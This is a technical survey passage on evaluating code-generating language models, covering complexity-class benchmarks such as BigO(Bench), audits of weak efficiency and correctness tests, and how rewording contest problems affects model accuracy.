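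*ShadowProbe* (2026), a tool that looks for code with hidden slow cases, first searches for a usable range of input sizes. On very small inputs, the language runtime's own activity distorts the timings, and on very large ones the program may not finish. The tool then picks sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and runs the program three times at each size.

### How BigO(Bench) assigns a complexity class

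Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, applied this idea to contest programs on a large scale. Their software estimates the complexity of a Python program in five steps:

1. A language model reads the problem and writes code that splits an example input into its parts, such as a number and an array. Chambon and colleagues obtained working code for 82% of the problems.
2. The software enlarges these parts, separately and together, up to 3,072 times their original size. It ignores the limits in the problem statement.
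3. It runs the program ten times on each input and records running time and peak memory. For running time it normally keeps the lowest reading, because interference from other processes only makes a run slower.
4. It fits a curve for each candidate class, such as c·n or c·n log n, and picks the one with the smallest error. A penalty on complicated classes stops them from winning merely because they are more flexible.
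5. It combines the results for the separate parts into one label. A program that reads two arrays of lengths n and m might receive O(n + m) or O(n × m).

The time-complexity labels depend more on large inputs than on repeated runs. When Chambon and colleagues ran each input once instead of ten times, 96.6% of the labels stayed the same. When they kept the ten runs but enlarged inputs to at most 32 times their original size, 44.4% stayed the same, with about the same amount of computation.

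The dataset contains 3,105 problems and 1,190,250 human solutions from CodeContests. To test models, Chambon and colleagues selected 311 problems for running time and 308 for memory, nearly all with accepted solutions in more than one class.

A human review of 125 solutions for each measure agreed with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels. Chambon and colleagues had already removed solutions with unstable labels from these test sets, so the labels in the full dataset are probably less accurate. Before that filtering, repeated runs gave a consistent time label in 91.9% of cases. Among single-variable classes, the software most often confused O(n) with O(n log n).

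Errors of this size may matter little for comparing models, because a wrong label usually affects all of them. Chambon and colleagues deliberately changed up to about 15% of the labels. In nearly every test, at most 3 of 66 pairs of models switched order in the ranking, but when the task was naming memory classes, one kind of label change reversed nine pairs.

### Naming a class and writing a program to fit it

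BigO(Bench) gives models two main tasks. In the first, a model is given a problem and a human solution and must identify the solution's complexity. In the second, it is given a problem and a required complexity and must write a correct program in that class. The table gives single-attempt results on running time for six of the 14 models, all from 2024 or 2025 and now superseded. "All classes" is the share of problems for which a model met every required class.

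| Model | Solves the problem, any class | Names the class | Writes the fastest class | Writes a slower class | Writes all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 63.1% | 51.8% | 15.6% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 64.2% | 46.5% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 61.3% | 43.5% | 15.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.3% | 57.4% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
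| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 58.2% | 25.7% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 23.7% | 56.0% | 14.9% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The models differ far less in naming complexity than in solving problems. The best model scored 64.2% on time complexity, roughly midway between the 39.5% for always answering O(n) and the practical maximum of about 84%, which is what a model that always gave the textbook answer would score because the labels contain errors. On memory, the best model scored 47.7%, barely more than the 45.4% for always answering O(n).

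Chambon and colleagues emphasize the "all classes" column, where no model exceeds 6.5%, and contrast it with the much higher share of problems that models solve. But this score penalizes programs for being faster than requested. One task was to remove one of n segments so that the remaining ones overlap as much as possible. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B was prompted for an O(n log n) program and wrote a correct O(n) one, which counted as a failure.

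When models failed to produce a program in a requested slower class, 61% to 94% of their attempts, depending on the model, were in a faster class than requested, and at most 12% were in a slower one. Adding a redundant sort would have turned the O(n) program for the segment problem into an O(n log n) program, but the models rarely made such changes. Writing a faster program than requested fails to follow the instruction, though no contest would penalize it.

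The wording of the request explains only part of this. By the strict definition, an O(n) program is also O(n log n), so it technically satisfies a request for O(n log n). Big-Theta notation, Θ(n log n), excludes such a program because it means growth at exactly that rate. Using this notation in the prompt raised the "all classes" score of another model, QwQ 32B, from 8.3% to 11.7% but did not help Llama 3.3 70B.

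The "writes the fastest class" column is more useful for contest programming. Nemotron-Ultra's 51.8% there is still well below the 80.0% of problems it solved when it could use any method. When asked for the fastest class, 58% of its failures were correct programs in another class. Some of the gap may come from labelling errors, since the software must place each new program in exactly the right class.

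How well a model names the complexity of a solution is only weakly related to how well it writes a solution with a required complexity. Within each of ten models, the correlation between the two skills across individual problems and classes was between 0.04 and 0.26. Chambon and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of each task. Training on naming raised its score for naming every time class of a problem from 33.8% to 36.5%, while training on writing lowered its score for writing solutions in every class from 3.1% to 1.2%.

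Contamination could have inflated all these scores, because the problems and their solutions were public before most of the models appeared. A later Meta model, described in *CWM* (2025), ranked second on the benchmark's leaderboard for identifying time complexity but did less well on memory.

### Complexity tests from 2026

AlgoBench, published in July 2026, counts a program as time-optimal only if it passes the tests and meets a target time complexity. The complexity requirement lowers scores by an average of 20.1% for older models and 24.0% for the latest ones, so even the latest models still write programs that pass the tests but use an algorithm slower than the target.

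*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) found fewer problems when it tested ten standard graph algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. It timed programs from the 93 of 156 combinations of model and algorithm that had passed a correctness test. The running time of most programs grew at about the textbook rate. However, the timing test accepted any slope within 0.4 of the expected one, which is too coarse to detect an extra factor of log n. Textbook algorithms are also easier to recall than the algorithm for an unfamiliar contest problem.

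The study also shows that the shape of the input can make a slow program hard to detect. On a graph with V points and E connections, an efficient version of Dijkstra's method takes O(E log V) steps, while a simpler one takes O(V²). In a dense graph, where E is close to V², the two running times grow at nearly the same rate. In a sparse graph, where E is only about V log V, the slopes are close to 1 for the efficient version and 2 for the simpler one, so the difference is easy to measure.

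*AlgoSkill* (2026) uses a language model to judge the time complexity of each correct program from its code, instead of measuring running times, and compares the result with the known optimum. On 200 generated problems, 89% of the correct programs written with AlgoSkill's method were time-optimal, compared with 45% when a model answered directly. This approach avoids timing noise, but it relies on the model identifying complexity correctly, which models failed to do in many BigO(Bench) cases. The percentages also cover only correct programs, so the two methods may have been compared on different problems.

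### DynaCode measures a different kind of complexity

*DynaCode* (2025) also calls itself a complexity-aware benchmark, but it measures how complicated the code's structure is. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program:

v = E − N + 2P,

where N is the number of blocks of code, E the number of possible jumps between them and P the number of separate parts. A program with one loop has v = 2 whether the loop runs n times or n² times, so v reveals nothing about how running time grows.

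DynaCode combines short Python tasks into larger ones in which functions call each other in 16 different patterns. It does not scale inputs, and its score is ordinary pass@1, although a survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes it as using larger inputs to expose inefficient code. Twelve models scored 16.8% to 45.7% lower on DynaCode than on MBPP+, a set of separate short tasks.

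### Complexity classes compared with seconds

Complexity classes are useful mainly because they don't depend on the speed of the machine. A processor that is twice as fast halves every running time in the first table but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Complexity classes can therefore be compared across machines, which is hard to do with wall-clock scores. They also predict how running time will grow on inputs larger than any in the tests.

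The measured complexity class can still depend on the programming language. When Python removes the first item of a list, it has to move all the others, so a graph search that uses a list as its queue can take quadratic time even though the code looks linear. A reader could easily miss this, but timing the code on large inputs reveals it.

Complexity classes ignore constant factors. A program that takes 2n steps and one that takes 100n steps are both O(n), although the second does fifty times as much work. For small inputs, a program in a higher complexity class can be faster. If one program takes n² steps and another takes 100·n log₂ n, the quadratic one is faster until n reaches about 1,000. A contest with a low limit on n may therefore accept a quadratic program, which BigO(Bench) still labels O(n²).

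Chambon and colleagues measure constant factors separately by comparing the fitted coefficient c of a model's program with those of human solutions in the same class. Qwen3 32B's best program out of 20 attempts beat 79.6% of the human solutions on average, but this average covers only problems and classes where all six models in the comparison succeeded. When failures counted as zero, the average fell to 44.0%. Taking the best of 20 attempts also favours the model, since each human solution is counted individually.

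Time complexity doesn't measure memory use, so BigO(Bench) and AlgoBench assess memory separately. Among the older models in AlgoBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between its time and memory scores, at 19.1%, while GPT-5.4 had none.

A class also describes only one kind of input, usually the worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, takes about n log n steps on randomly ordered data but n² on some arrangements, so a worst-case label can make a program that is nearly always fast look slow.

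Measurements can also miss the worst case. A hash table normally stores n numbers in linear time, but someone who knows how Python places them can choose numbers that it will try to put in the same positions, which makes the time quadratic. Random inputs will almost never contain such a set. A label from BigO(Bench) therefore reflects the worst growth among the inputs it tried, and the true worst case may be slower.

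## Audits of benchmark tests

Speed scores and pass rates are only as reliable as the tests used to produce them. Researchers can audit a benchmark by running its tests on programs of known quality and checking whether the results distinguish good programs from bad ones.

### Re-testing four efficiency benchmarks

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each of the 1,538 tasks comes with a reference solution and a faster alternative. If a benchmark's tests can't show that the alternative is faster, they probably can't show that a model's program is faster either.

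Le and colleagues ran both programs 30 times on the benchmark's own inputs, with nothing else running on the machine. EffiBench and Mercury had timed each program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six. Le and colleagues compared the two sets of times with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all 60 running times together and checks whether the second program has more of the low ranks than chance would explain.

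The second program was significantly faster on 94 tasks, or 6.11%. Most of these differences are probably real, although a 5% significance threshold would flag about 77 tasks by chance if no program were truly faster. On 92 of the 94 tasks the difference was large, meaning that a random run of the second program beat a random run of the reference at least 47 percentage points more often than it lost. Chance rarely produces a gap that large.

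### Why the other programs did not look faster

Two of the researchers compared the programs by hand for 308 of the 1,444 undecided tasks and found no meaningful change in 99. In 80 of these, the second program differed from the reference only in its names or the arrangement of its code. In four, an equivalent built-in function replaced a hand-written loop or library call, and in 15 the two programs were identical. One program listed as faster in Mercury differs only in the order of its conditions.

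In the other 209 cases, the second program used a better algorithm (183) or a better data structure (26), but the inputs were too small or too simple for this to matter. One task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The reference program checks every group of three, which takes O(n³) time, while the second program stores values in a set and takes O(n²). The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which form 20 groups of three and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers would have about 166 million groups of three but only about 500,000 pairs.

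Le and colleagues then used language models to generate heavier tests. One component writes tests with demanding inputs, a second diagnoses any that fail on the reference solution, and a third repairs them. The system produces up to ten tests per task and keeps only those the reference passes. They ran it on 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 with no meaningful change. Tests from DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed a significant speed-up on 323 tasks (24.0%), and tests from GPT-4o did so on 342 (25.4%). Tests from COFFE, an earlier generator, revealed one on at most 27 tasks.

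| Benchmark | Source of the second program | Tasks | Faster on original tests | Undecided tasks resolved by DeepSeek's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 | 5.6% | 18% |
| ENAMEL | Human optimization | 164 | 6.7% | 62% |
| EvalPerf | Human optimization | 118 | 13.6% | 38% |
| Mercury | Fast LeetCode submissions | 256 | 4.3% | 18% |

The heavier tests confirmed a speed-up far more often on tasks where people had optimized the second program. On those tasks, small inputs had hidden real improvements. On EffiBench, many of the second programs may not be faster. In EffiBench's own results, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accepted programs took about three times as long as the references. That model also solved fewer than half of the problems, and Le and colleagues counted programs that failed tests as not faster. Leaving EffiBench out hardly changes the overall result. The second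 program was significantly faster on 38 of the remaining 538 tasks, or 7.1%.

Le and colleagues' ENAMEL figure may come from HumanEval's small original tests. They count 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, while ENAMEL covers only 142 of those tasks and generates its inputs with expert-written programs. Their ENAMEL tests also include the six-number list. ENAMEL's paper, *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024), shows how much the inputs matter on a task that asks whether a number is prime. Random inputs exposed neither a correct but slow program nor a fast but wrong one, while the expert-written generator exposed both.

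The heavier tests confirmed only 94 (DeepSeek-V3.1) or 102 (GPT-4o) of the 209 promising changes. For the rest, the new inputs may still miss the slow part of the code, or the change may not help in practice. The generator also sometimes makes mistakes. In one case, it tested a helper function that existed only in the reference solution, so its tests could not run on the second program.

### Which efficiency results this weakens

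The audit mainly weakens findings that two programs or two models are about equally fast, since small inputs may have hidden a difference. Mercury's Beyond score is especially affected because it places a program between the slowest and fastest human solutions. If the inputs are too small to separate those solutions, much of the range between them is noise.

Light tests also hid differences between models. Le and colleagues counted how often programs by three models were significantly faster than the reference, first on the original tests and then on DeepSeek's heavier ones. The share of tasks where this happened rose from 9.8% to 44.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 6.2% to 25.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 5.2% to 17.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order stayed the same, but the gap between first and last grew from 4.6 to 26.4 percentage points.

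The threefold slowdown that EffiBench reports for GPT-4 is too large to be timing noise, but given the audit, poor algorithms are an even less likely explanation. In one task, the program must find the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character. The longest test string has ten characters, too few for the choice of algorithm to matter much.

The audit's findings don't apply to PerfArena, which selects problems where human running times differ widely and repeats each measurement seven times, or to BigO(Bench), whose software enlarges the inputs until growth becomes visible. They apply only partly to EvalPerf, because its scores count processor instructions, while Le and colleagues measured time. The audit did not cover EffiBench-X, so it neither confirms nor weakens that benchmark's results.

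### False positives and slow positives

Weak tests also inflate pass rates. A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests. A slow positive is a program that gives correct answers too slowly for the problem's stated limits but passes because the tests lack large inputs.

In 2022, Li and colleagues measured both in several datasets, including APPS, a 2021 collection of 10,000 problems, and their own CodeContests. For each dataset they took 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

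| Dataset | Tests per problem | False positives | False or slow positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Most tasks have no time limit |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The false positive rate in CodeContests fell from 62% to 4% after extra tests were generated and problems with too few tests were dropped. But slow positives still made up 42% of the accepted programs in the sample. The extra tests came from small changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters, which hardly alter an input's length. The largest inputs were also missing from the original tests, because Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. For the problem Same Differences, 400 characters hold an array of about 200 one-digit numbers, which even the pairwise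 program processes almost instantly.

These percentages are rough because each is based on 50 programs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 60% for the 46% figure and from 1% to 13% for the 4% figure. Li and colleagues also sampled up to a million programs for each CodeContests problem, which makes it more likely that a faulty one passes the tests. A model that submits one program per problem would probably have a lower rate.

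Slow positives matter most on problems where a simple method is easy to find and the hard part is making it fast enough. AlphaCode's best score on the CodeContests validation problems, 34.2%, therefore probably includes some problems whose main difficulty, speed, it didn't overcome. Its contest rating doesn't have this flaw, because Li and colleagues obtained it by submitting programs to Codeforces.

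Having too few tests also inflates the scores of newer models. In *OJBench* (2025), the scores of all models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as the number of tests rose.

### Checking tests against known submissions

Reading programs by hand is slow, so later studies use human submissions that a contest site has already judged. They run a new set of tests on both accepted and failed submissions and calculate two rates:

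true positive rate (TPR) = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate (TNR) = wrong programs rejected / all wrong programs

A TNR of 90% means that one wrong program in ten passes. Both rates are necessary because, as *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out, a judge that rejected everything would look perfect on a collection of faulty programs. The labels need checking too. For its own collection of 900 programs from the USA Computing Olympiad, the same study reran every program on the official tests and kept only those that reproduced their original score.

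A low TPR often means that some tests are invalid. For example, a problem's constraints may rule out cycles in a graph, but a randomly altered input may contain one. A correct program can then crash or give an unexpected answer. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified invalid tests as one of the main causes of wrong judgments in CodeContests. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that only 71.41% of CodeContests' tests met the problems' constraints.

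The two rates show how far weak tests inflate a score. If a share p of a model's programs is truly correct, then

measured pass rate = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p).

Suppose the tests accept 98% of correct programs and reject 79% of wrong ones. On easy problems where 80% of the model's programs are correct, the measured pass rate is 83%. On hard problems where only 5% are correct, it is 25%, five times the true rate. The tests inflate scores far more on hard problems because more of the programs are wrong, and the tests accept 21% of wrong programs.

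This calculation assumes that the tests catch models' errors as often as they catch people's, which may not be true. *AutoCode* (2025) therefore also checks its tests on programs written by language models, using 33 submissions for each of 720 recent Codeforces problems.

### Generated and expert-checked tests

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced the altered inputs in CodeContests with newly generated ones. A language model predicts likely mistakes from the problem statement and writes a program that generates inputs, including very large ones. A second model writes a validator, a program that checks each input against the problem's constraints, and the first model corrects whatever the validator rejects. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. If the validator omits a constraint, it will accept inputs that violate it.

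On 1.72 million human submissions, the new tests were more accurate than the old ones, particularly at accepting correct programs. About twice as many problems met the same minimum true positive and true negative rates with the new tests.

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added human experts to this method. The benchmark has 456 problems from ICPC events and informatics olympiads, and more than 30,000 human solutions for checking the tests. Reviewers first corrected the validators. Then 67 experienced contestants, most rated above 2000 on Codeforces, wrote inputs to catch the wrong solutions that the generated tests had missed.

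HardTests, a 2025 dataset, also relies on generated tests. *CodeHacker* measured its error rates on 2,000 problems, along with those of CodeContests. Invalid tests were removed from both datasets first, so the TPR for CodeContests in the table is higher than it would be for the published dataset.

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, valid tests only | 98.96% | 76.33% |
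| HardTests, valid tests only | 98.33% | 79.25% |
| AetherCode, generated tests only | 100% | 89.9% |
| AetherCode, with experts' tests | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, HardTests catches only slightly more wrong programs than CodeContests. The AetherCode figures come from different problems and submissions, so part of its lead may be due to errors that were easier to catch. Its final 100% is not an estimate for new programs, because the experts wrote tests against the same submissions that produced the figure. To guard against errors missing from the collected submissions, reviewers who each had at least three ICPC gold medals wrote more wrong and slow programs and added tests for missing cases.

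A comparison on newer problems suggests that the CodeContests+ method still misses a fair number of errors. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 596 model-written programs that passed the sample tests of 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. Several test-generation methods together exposed logic errors in 63 of the programs. With up to 50 inputs per problem, the CodeContests+ method caught 81% of these 63, while a coding agent (a language model that can run and revise its own code) caught 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 to 33 percentage points. Both methods probably catch a smaller share of all faulty programs, because the 63 include only those that at least one method found.

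### Submitting to the contest site's own judge

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the original site's judge, as ProBench does, instead of building its own tests. A bot submits each model's programs to Codeforces and reads the verdicts, which Quan and colleagues also use to calculate contest ratings. The programs run on the same machines and under the same time limits as human contestants' programs. The judge also handles the roughly 30% of problems that accept several correct answers. Codeforces checks these with special programs that outsiders usually can't obtain.

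Quan and colleagues say the method has zero false positives. That is true by definition if the official verdict is the standard of correctness, but it isn't a measured error rate. According to the AetherCode paper, large experiments are also difficult because Codeforces prohibits automated access to its judging interface and restricts how often an account can submit.

Xie and colleagues showed that official tests can also be wrong on AtCoder, another contest site. They gave a coding agent the problem statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems and asked it to write difficult inputs. They then ran 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted. An output counted as wrong only if it disagreed with the consensus of eight other accepted solutions on a valid input, and further checks settled disputes. In 125 cases, nearly all on a single problem, a larger group of accepted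 solutions agreed with the suspected program.

The agent found 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the submissions. Four other agents brought the total to 906, or 4.4%. The sample covers only the first 200 accepted C++ submissions per problem, so these aren't error rates for AtCoder as a whole, and Codeforces' tests may be better or worse. The official tests still caught 93.6% of known logic errors, slightly more than any agent's tests, which caught 91.9% to 93.2%. Xie and colleagues left out programs whose only fault was slowness, because they couldn't tell which slow solutions the problem setters had meant to allow.

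## Rewording a problem without changing its answer

To measure how much a model's success depends on a problem's wording, researchers use answer-preserving rewrites, which change the statement but not which programs are correct. One such rewrite turns the problem Same Differences into one about a row of plants. Researchers give a model both the original and the rewrite and run its programs on the same tests, so only the wording differs.

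### Drops, flips and robust success

Suppose a model writes one program for each wording of 100 problems, with these results:

| | Solved when reworded | Failed when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as written | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Failed as written | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, or two percentage points. Some studies, including *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), divide the drop by the original score, which gives a relative drop of 2/80, or 2.5%. Relative drops can look large for weak models. For example, a model that goes from solving four problems to solving two has a relative drop of 50%.

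The drop hides most of the changes, because the ten gains cancel ten of the twelve losses. The flip rate counts both:

flip rate = (successes lost + successes gained) / problems = (12 + 10) / 100 = 22%.

Robust success is the share of problems that the model solves in both wordings, here 68%.

These results provide no evidence that the new wording is harder. If each of the 22 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur about 83% of the time.

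Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, a benchmark of how well code models cope with small changes to their prompts, extended robust success to several rewordings and samples. The model writes n programs for each of s rewordings. These form n rounds, each with one program per rewording. If every program passes in r of the rounds, the score for one problem is

robust pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

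This is the pass@k formula with rounds in place of programs. With a single round, it gives the share of problems for which the model solves every rewording. The robust pass score in the example is 78% because the original wording is not one of the s versions. If it were, the score would be 68%.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of ReCode's developers, shows that the measured loss also grows with s, the number of rewordings used. Some of this growth is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version solves all five only 59% of the time.

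### Flips between identical runs

A model can also switch between solving and failing a problem when the wording stays the same, because its programs vary from run to run. Suppose the model in the example always solves 60 of the problems and solves each of the other 40 half the time. It then solves 80 problems on average, but two runs on the same wording will give different results on about 20 problems and will both succeed on about 70.

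Researchers therefore have to subtract the flips between repeated runs. Here rewording raises the flip rate by only two points, from 20% to 22%, and lowers robust success by two points, from 70% to 68%. Without the repeated runs, a reader might conclude that wording decides the outcome on more than a fifth of the problems.

Subtraction can still miss real effects. If a rewording cuts the chance of solving a problem from 50% to 10%, the chance of a flip stays at 50%, so the subtraction gives zero. Sampling several programs for each wording and comparing the success rates problem by problem can reveal the drop.

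*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) compares repeated attempts at the original statement with attempts at paraphrases. At least one of six attempts succeeded on 54.8% of the problems when all six used the original statement, and on 60.3% when one used the original and the other five each used a different paraphrase. Varying the wording therefore added 5.5 percentage points over repeating the original.

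### AlphaCode's sensitivity tests from 2022

Li and colleagues tested how AlphaCode responded to altered problem statements. The tests are old but still useful because they include both changes that should lower its performance and changes that should not.

Most of the tests used a version with one billion parameters. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted ten. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten passed.

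| Change to the statement | Meaning after the change | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.5% |
| Vaguer terms for "integer", "array" and "string" | Almost the same | 13.3% |
| Seven synonyms | Usually the same | 12.5% |
| New names for up to six variables, used consistently | The same | 12.1% |
| 30 typos | The same | 11.3% |
| No sample tests | The same, with less help | 10.4% |
| New names for up to six variables, used inconsistently | Contradictory | 10.1% |
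| Words moved by up to seven places | Garbled | 8.0% |
| No task description | Incomplete | 6.9% |
| 40% of words deleted | Garbled | 6.7% |
| No input and output specification | Incomplete | 4.8% |

Changes to a problem statement that kept its meaning and sample tests lowered the score by at most 2.2 points. The validation set had only 117 problems, so one point is about one problem. The score for unchanged statements also varied slightly, from 13.5% in one test to 13.75% in another. Reordering the sections of a statement gave scores between 12.9% and 14.4%. Only the larger drops, from garbled or incomplete statements, are clearly more than noise.

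Low sensitivity to wording is not always a good sign, as the renaming test shows. One version of the test renamed variables consistently, for example changing P to H everywhere, while the other gave each occurrence a random name, so the statement no longer made sense. AlphaCode's smallest model, with 300 million parameters, did about equally well on both, which suggests that it hardly used the variable names. Larger models handled consistent renaming better, and their performance dropped more with inconsistent renaming.

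Li and colleagues also reworded a simplified version of a problem called *Cherry*, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in an array. They drew 50,000 programs for each wording.

| Version of Cherry | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% |
| Longer, with a story | 19.4% |
| Calculation described in words | 19.7% |
| Smallest product instead of largest | 0.1% |
| Any two numbers instead of neighbours | 3.2% |
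| An undefined function instead of the product | 0.03% |

The longer version and the version in words keep the answer, and AlphaCode did slightly better on them. The rewordings in the last three rows change the answer. Their scores measure how often AlphaCode still solved the original task when the statement no longer described it, so a careful reader would score low. The fall from 17.1% to 0.1% is evidence that AlphaCode used the statement rather than simply producing a familiar program for arrays and products.

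Rewording a problem can change its difficulty without changing its answer. In *Mocha and Math*, the goal is to make the largest number in an array as small as possible. The contestant may repeatedly choose a stretch of the array and combine the numbers at its two ends, the next two inward, and so on, using bitwise AND, which keeps a binary digit 1 only where both numbers have one. The best result is the AND of the whole array, and the task in the simplified version is just to compute that value. The share of correct programs rose from 12% to 55% because the simplified version reveals the idea that a contestant is supposed to find.

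Li and colleagues simplified five problems in this way, and success rates rose by a factor of 3 to 90. The rise from 3.0% to 15.7% mentioned earlier is from one of them. These results show the value of a hint more than the effect of style. One of the five rewrites also changed the task slightly. The original accepts any stretch of a string with equal numbers of a's and b's, while the simplified statement asks for two different adjacent letters, so a program that prints a longer stretch is correct only for the original.

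### ReCode and short Python functions

Wang and colleagues built ReCode from HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP. They applied more than 30 kinds of automatic changes to the task descriptions, function names and, in some tests, half-written code that the model had to complete. The changes to descriptions include adding typos, substituting synonyms, changing the tense, and translating the text into German and back.

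One task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. InCoder-6B, a 2022 model, solved it by checking whether removing duplicates leaves the length unchanged. After back-translation reworded the question, the model wrote the same line but with "not equal" instead of "equal", which always gives the opposite answer. CodeGen-16B failed a different task once the function's name changed from remove_lowercase to removeLowercase.

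Across the benchmark, CodeGen was more robust than InCoder and GPT-J. All three models were most sensitive to changes in the half-written code, such as replacing a for loop with a while loop. That finding has little bearing on contest problems, whose statements rarely include code to complete.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, extended ReCode with six more kinds of change and two newer models, Llama 3 and CodeLlama. Changes to single words hurt performance most, and changes to whole sentences hurt it least. This may be because back-translation usually produces a fluent sentence, while automatic synonym replacement can destroy a technical term. In one ReCode example, "in a string" became "in a chain".

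ReCode's human reviewers judged that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. The rest can still matter when the measured drops are small. For example, if 10% of the rewrites change a task's meaning, a model that solves 80% of the original tasks and fails all of those rewrites would drop by eight percentage points, even if wording alone had no effect on it.

### *Chain-of-Code Collapse*

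In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested much larger changes. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each of 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench in seven ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how well each rewrite preserved the original task, where 10 meant a purely cosmetic change.

| Rewrite | Instruction to the rewriting model | Average preservation score |
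|---|---|---|
| Story | Tell the problem as an engaging story | 8.89 |
| Game | Add players, robots or a challenge | 8.01 |
| New domain | Replace the terms, for example integers with salaries | 7.07 |
| Changed examples | Make the examples confusing but keep them correct | 6.71 |
| Extra constraints | Add irrelevant but realistic constraints | 3.82 |
| Soft negation | Reverse a detail of the task | 2.56 |
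| Hard negation | Reverse the goal, for example from largest to smallest | 1.83 |

Nine models, all now superseded, wrote one program for each version of a problem. Roh and colleagues report that rewriting the problems lowered accuracy by up to 42.1 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra constraints) and raised it by up to 35.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B with changed examples). However, their results include a larger drop of 54.3 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a new domain.

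However, the overall accuracies published for the rewritten problems are inconsistent with the results by difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published accuracy on the stories is 63.35%, but its accuracy was 48.5% on the easy problems, 34.0% on the medium ones and 47.1% on the hard ones, and an overall accuracy cannot be higher than all three of its parts. With one program for each of 100 problems, it should also be a whole-number percentage, as it is for the original problems. The overall figures for rewritten problems may measure something else, such as the share of individual tests passed.

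One can recalculate the overall accuracy from the results by difficulty, which fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems. Each cell in the table gives the published overall accuracy followed by the recalculated one, both in percent.

| Model | As written | Story | Game | New domain | Changed examples | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 97.4 / 94 | 96.9 / 94 | 89.8 / – | 93.1 / 85 | 95.5 / 90 |
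| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 63.4 / 41 | 50.0 / 35 | 35.7 / – | 62.9 / 38 | 47.9 / 26 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 91.2 / 81 | 86.8 / 69 | 75.5 / 54 | 84.1 / 69 | 83.8 / 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 90.4 / 80 | 89.8 / 79 | 72.5 / – | 95.0 / 89 | 88.8 / 77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 83.0 / 67 | 73.3 / 53 | 58.3 / 37 | 71.2 / 51 | 65.1 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 79.7 / 61 | 70.1 / 55 | 68.3 / – | 83.5 / 68 | 65.0 / 43 |
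| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 70.5 / 48 | 67.4 / 54 | 55.3 / 32 | 70.0 / 49 | 58.4 / 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 57.7 / 34 | 45.1 / 40 | 38.0 / 20 | 60.1 / 35 | 41.0 / 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 44.7 / 22 | 37.8 / 28 | 22.0 / 8 | 54.3 / 31 | 37.6 / 17 |

Four of the new-domain results can't be recalculated. For three models, the published score on easy problems matches the overall score, and the medium and hard scores match those for extra constraints, which looks like a copying error. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores don't fit the number of problems.

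Most of the surprising gains disappear in the recalculation. In the published figures, every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on stories than on the original problems. In the recalculated figures, only Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 8B did better, by two and three points. Llama's gain of 35.3 points with changed examples shrinks to 12. The drops become larger, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop with extra constraints grows from 42.1 points to 64.

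Random flips could explain many of the smaller changes. If 20 of 100 problems flip by chance, the net change has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a shift of up to nine points would not be unusual. The recalculated changes on stories all fall within that range, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With extra constraints, six of the nine models lost 16 points or more, which is too much for chance to explain.

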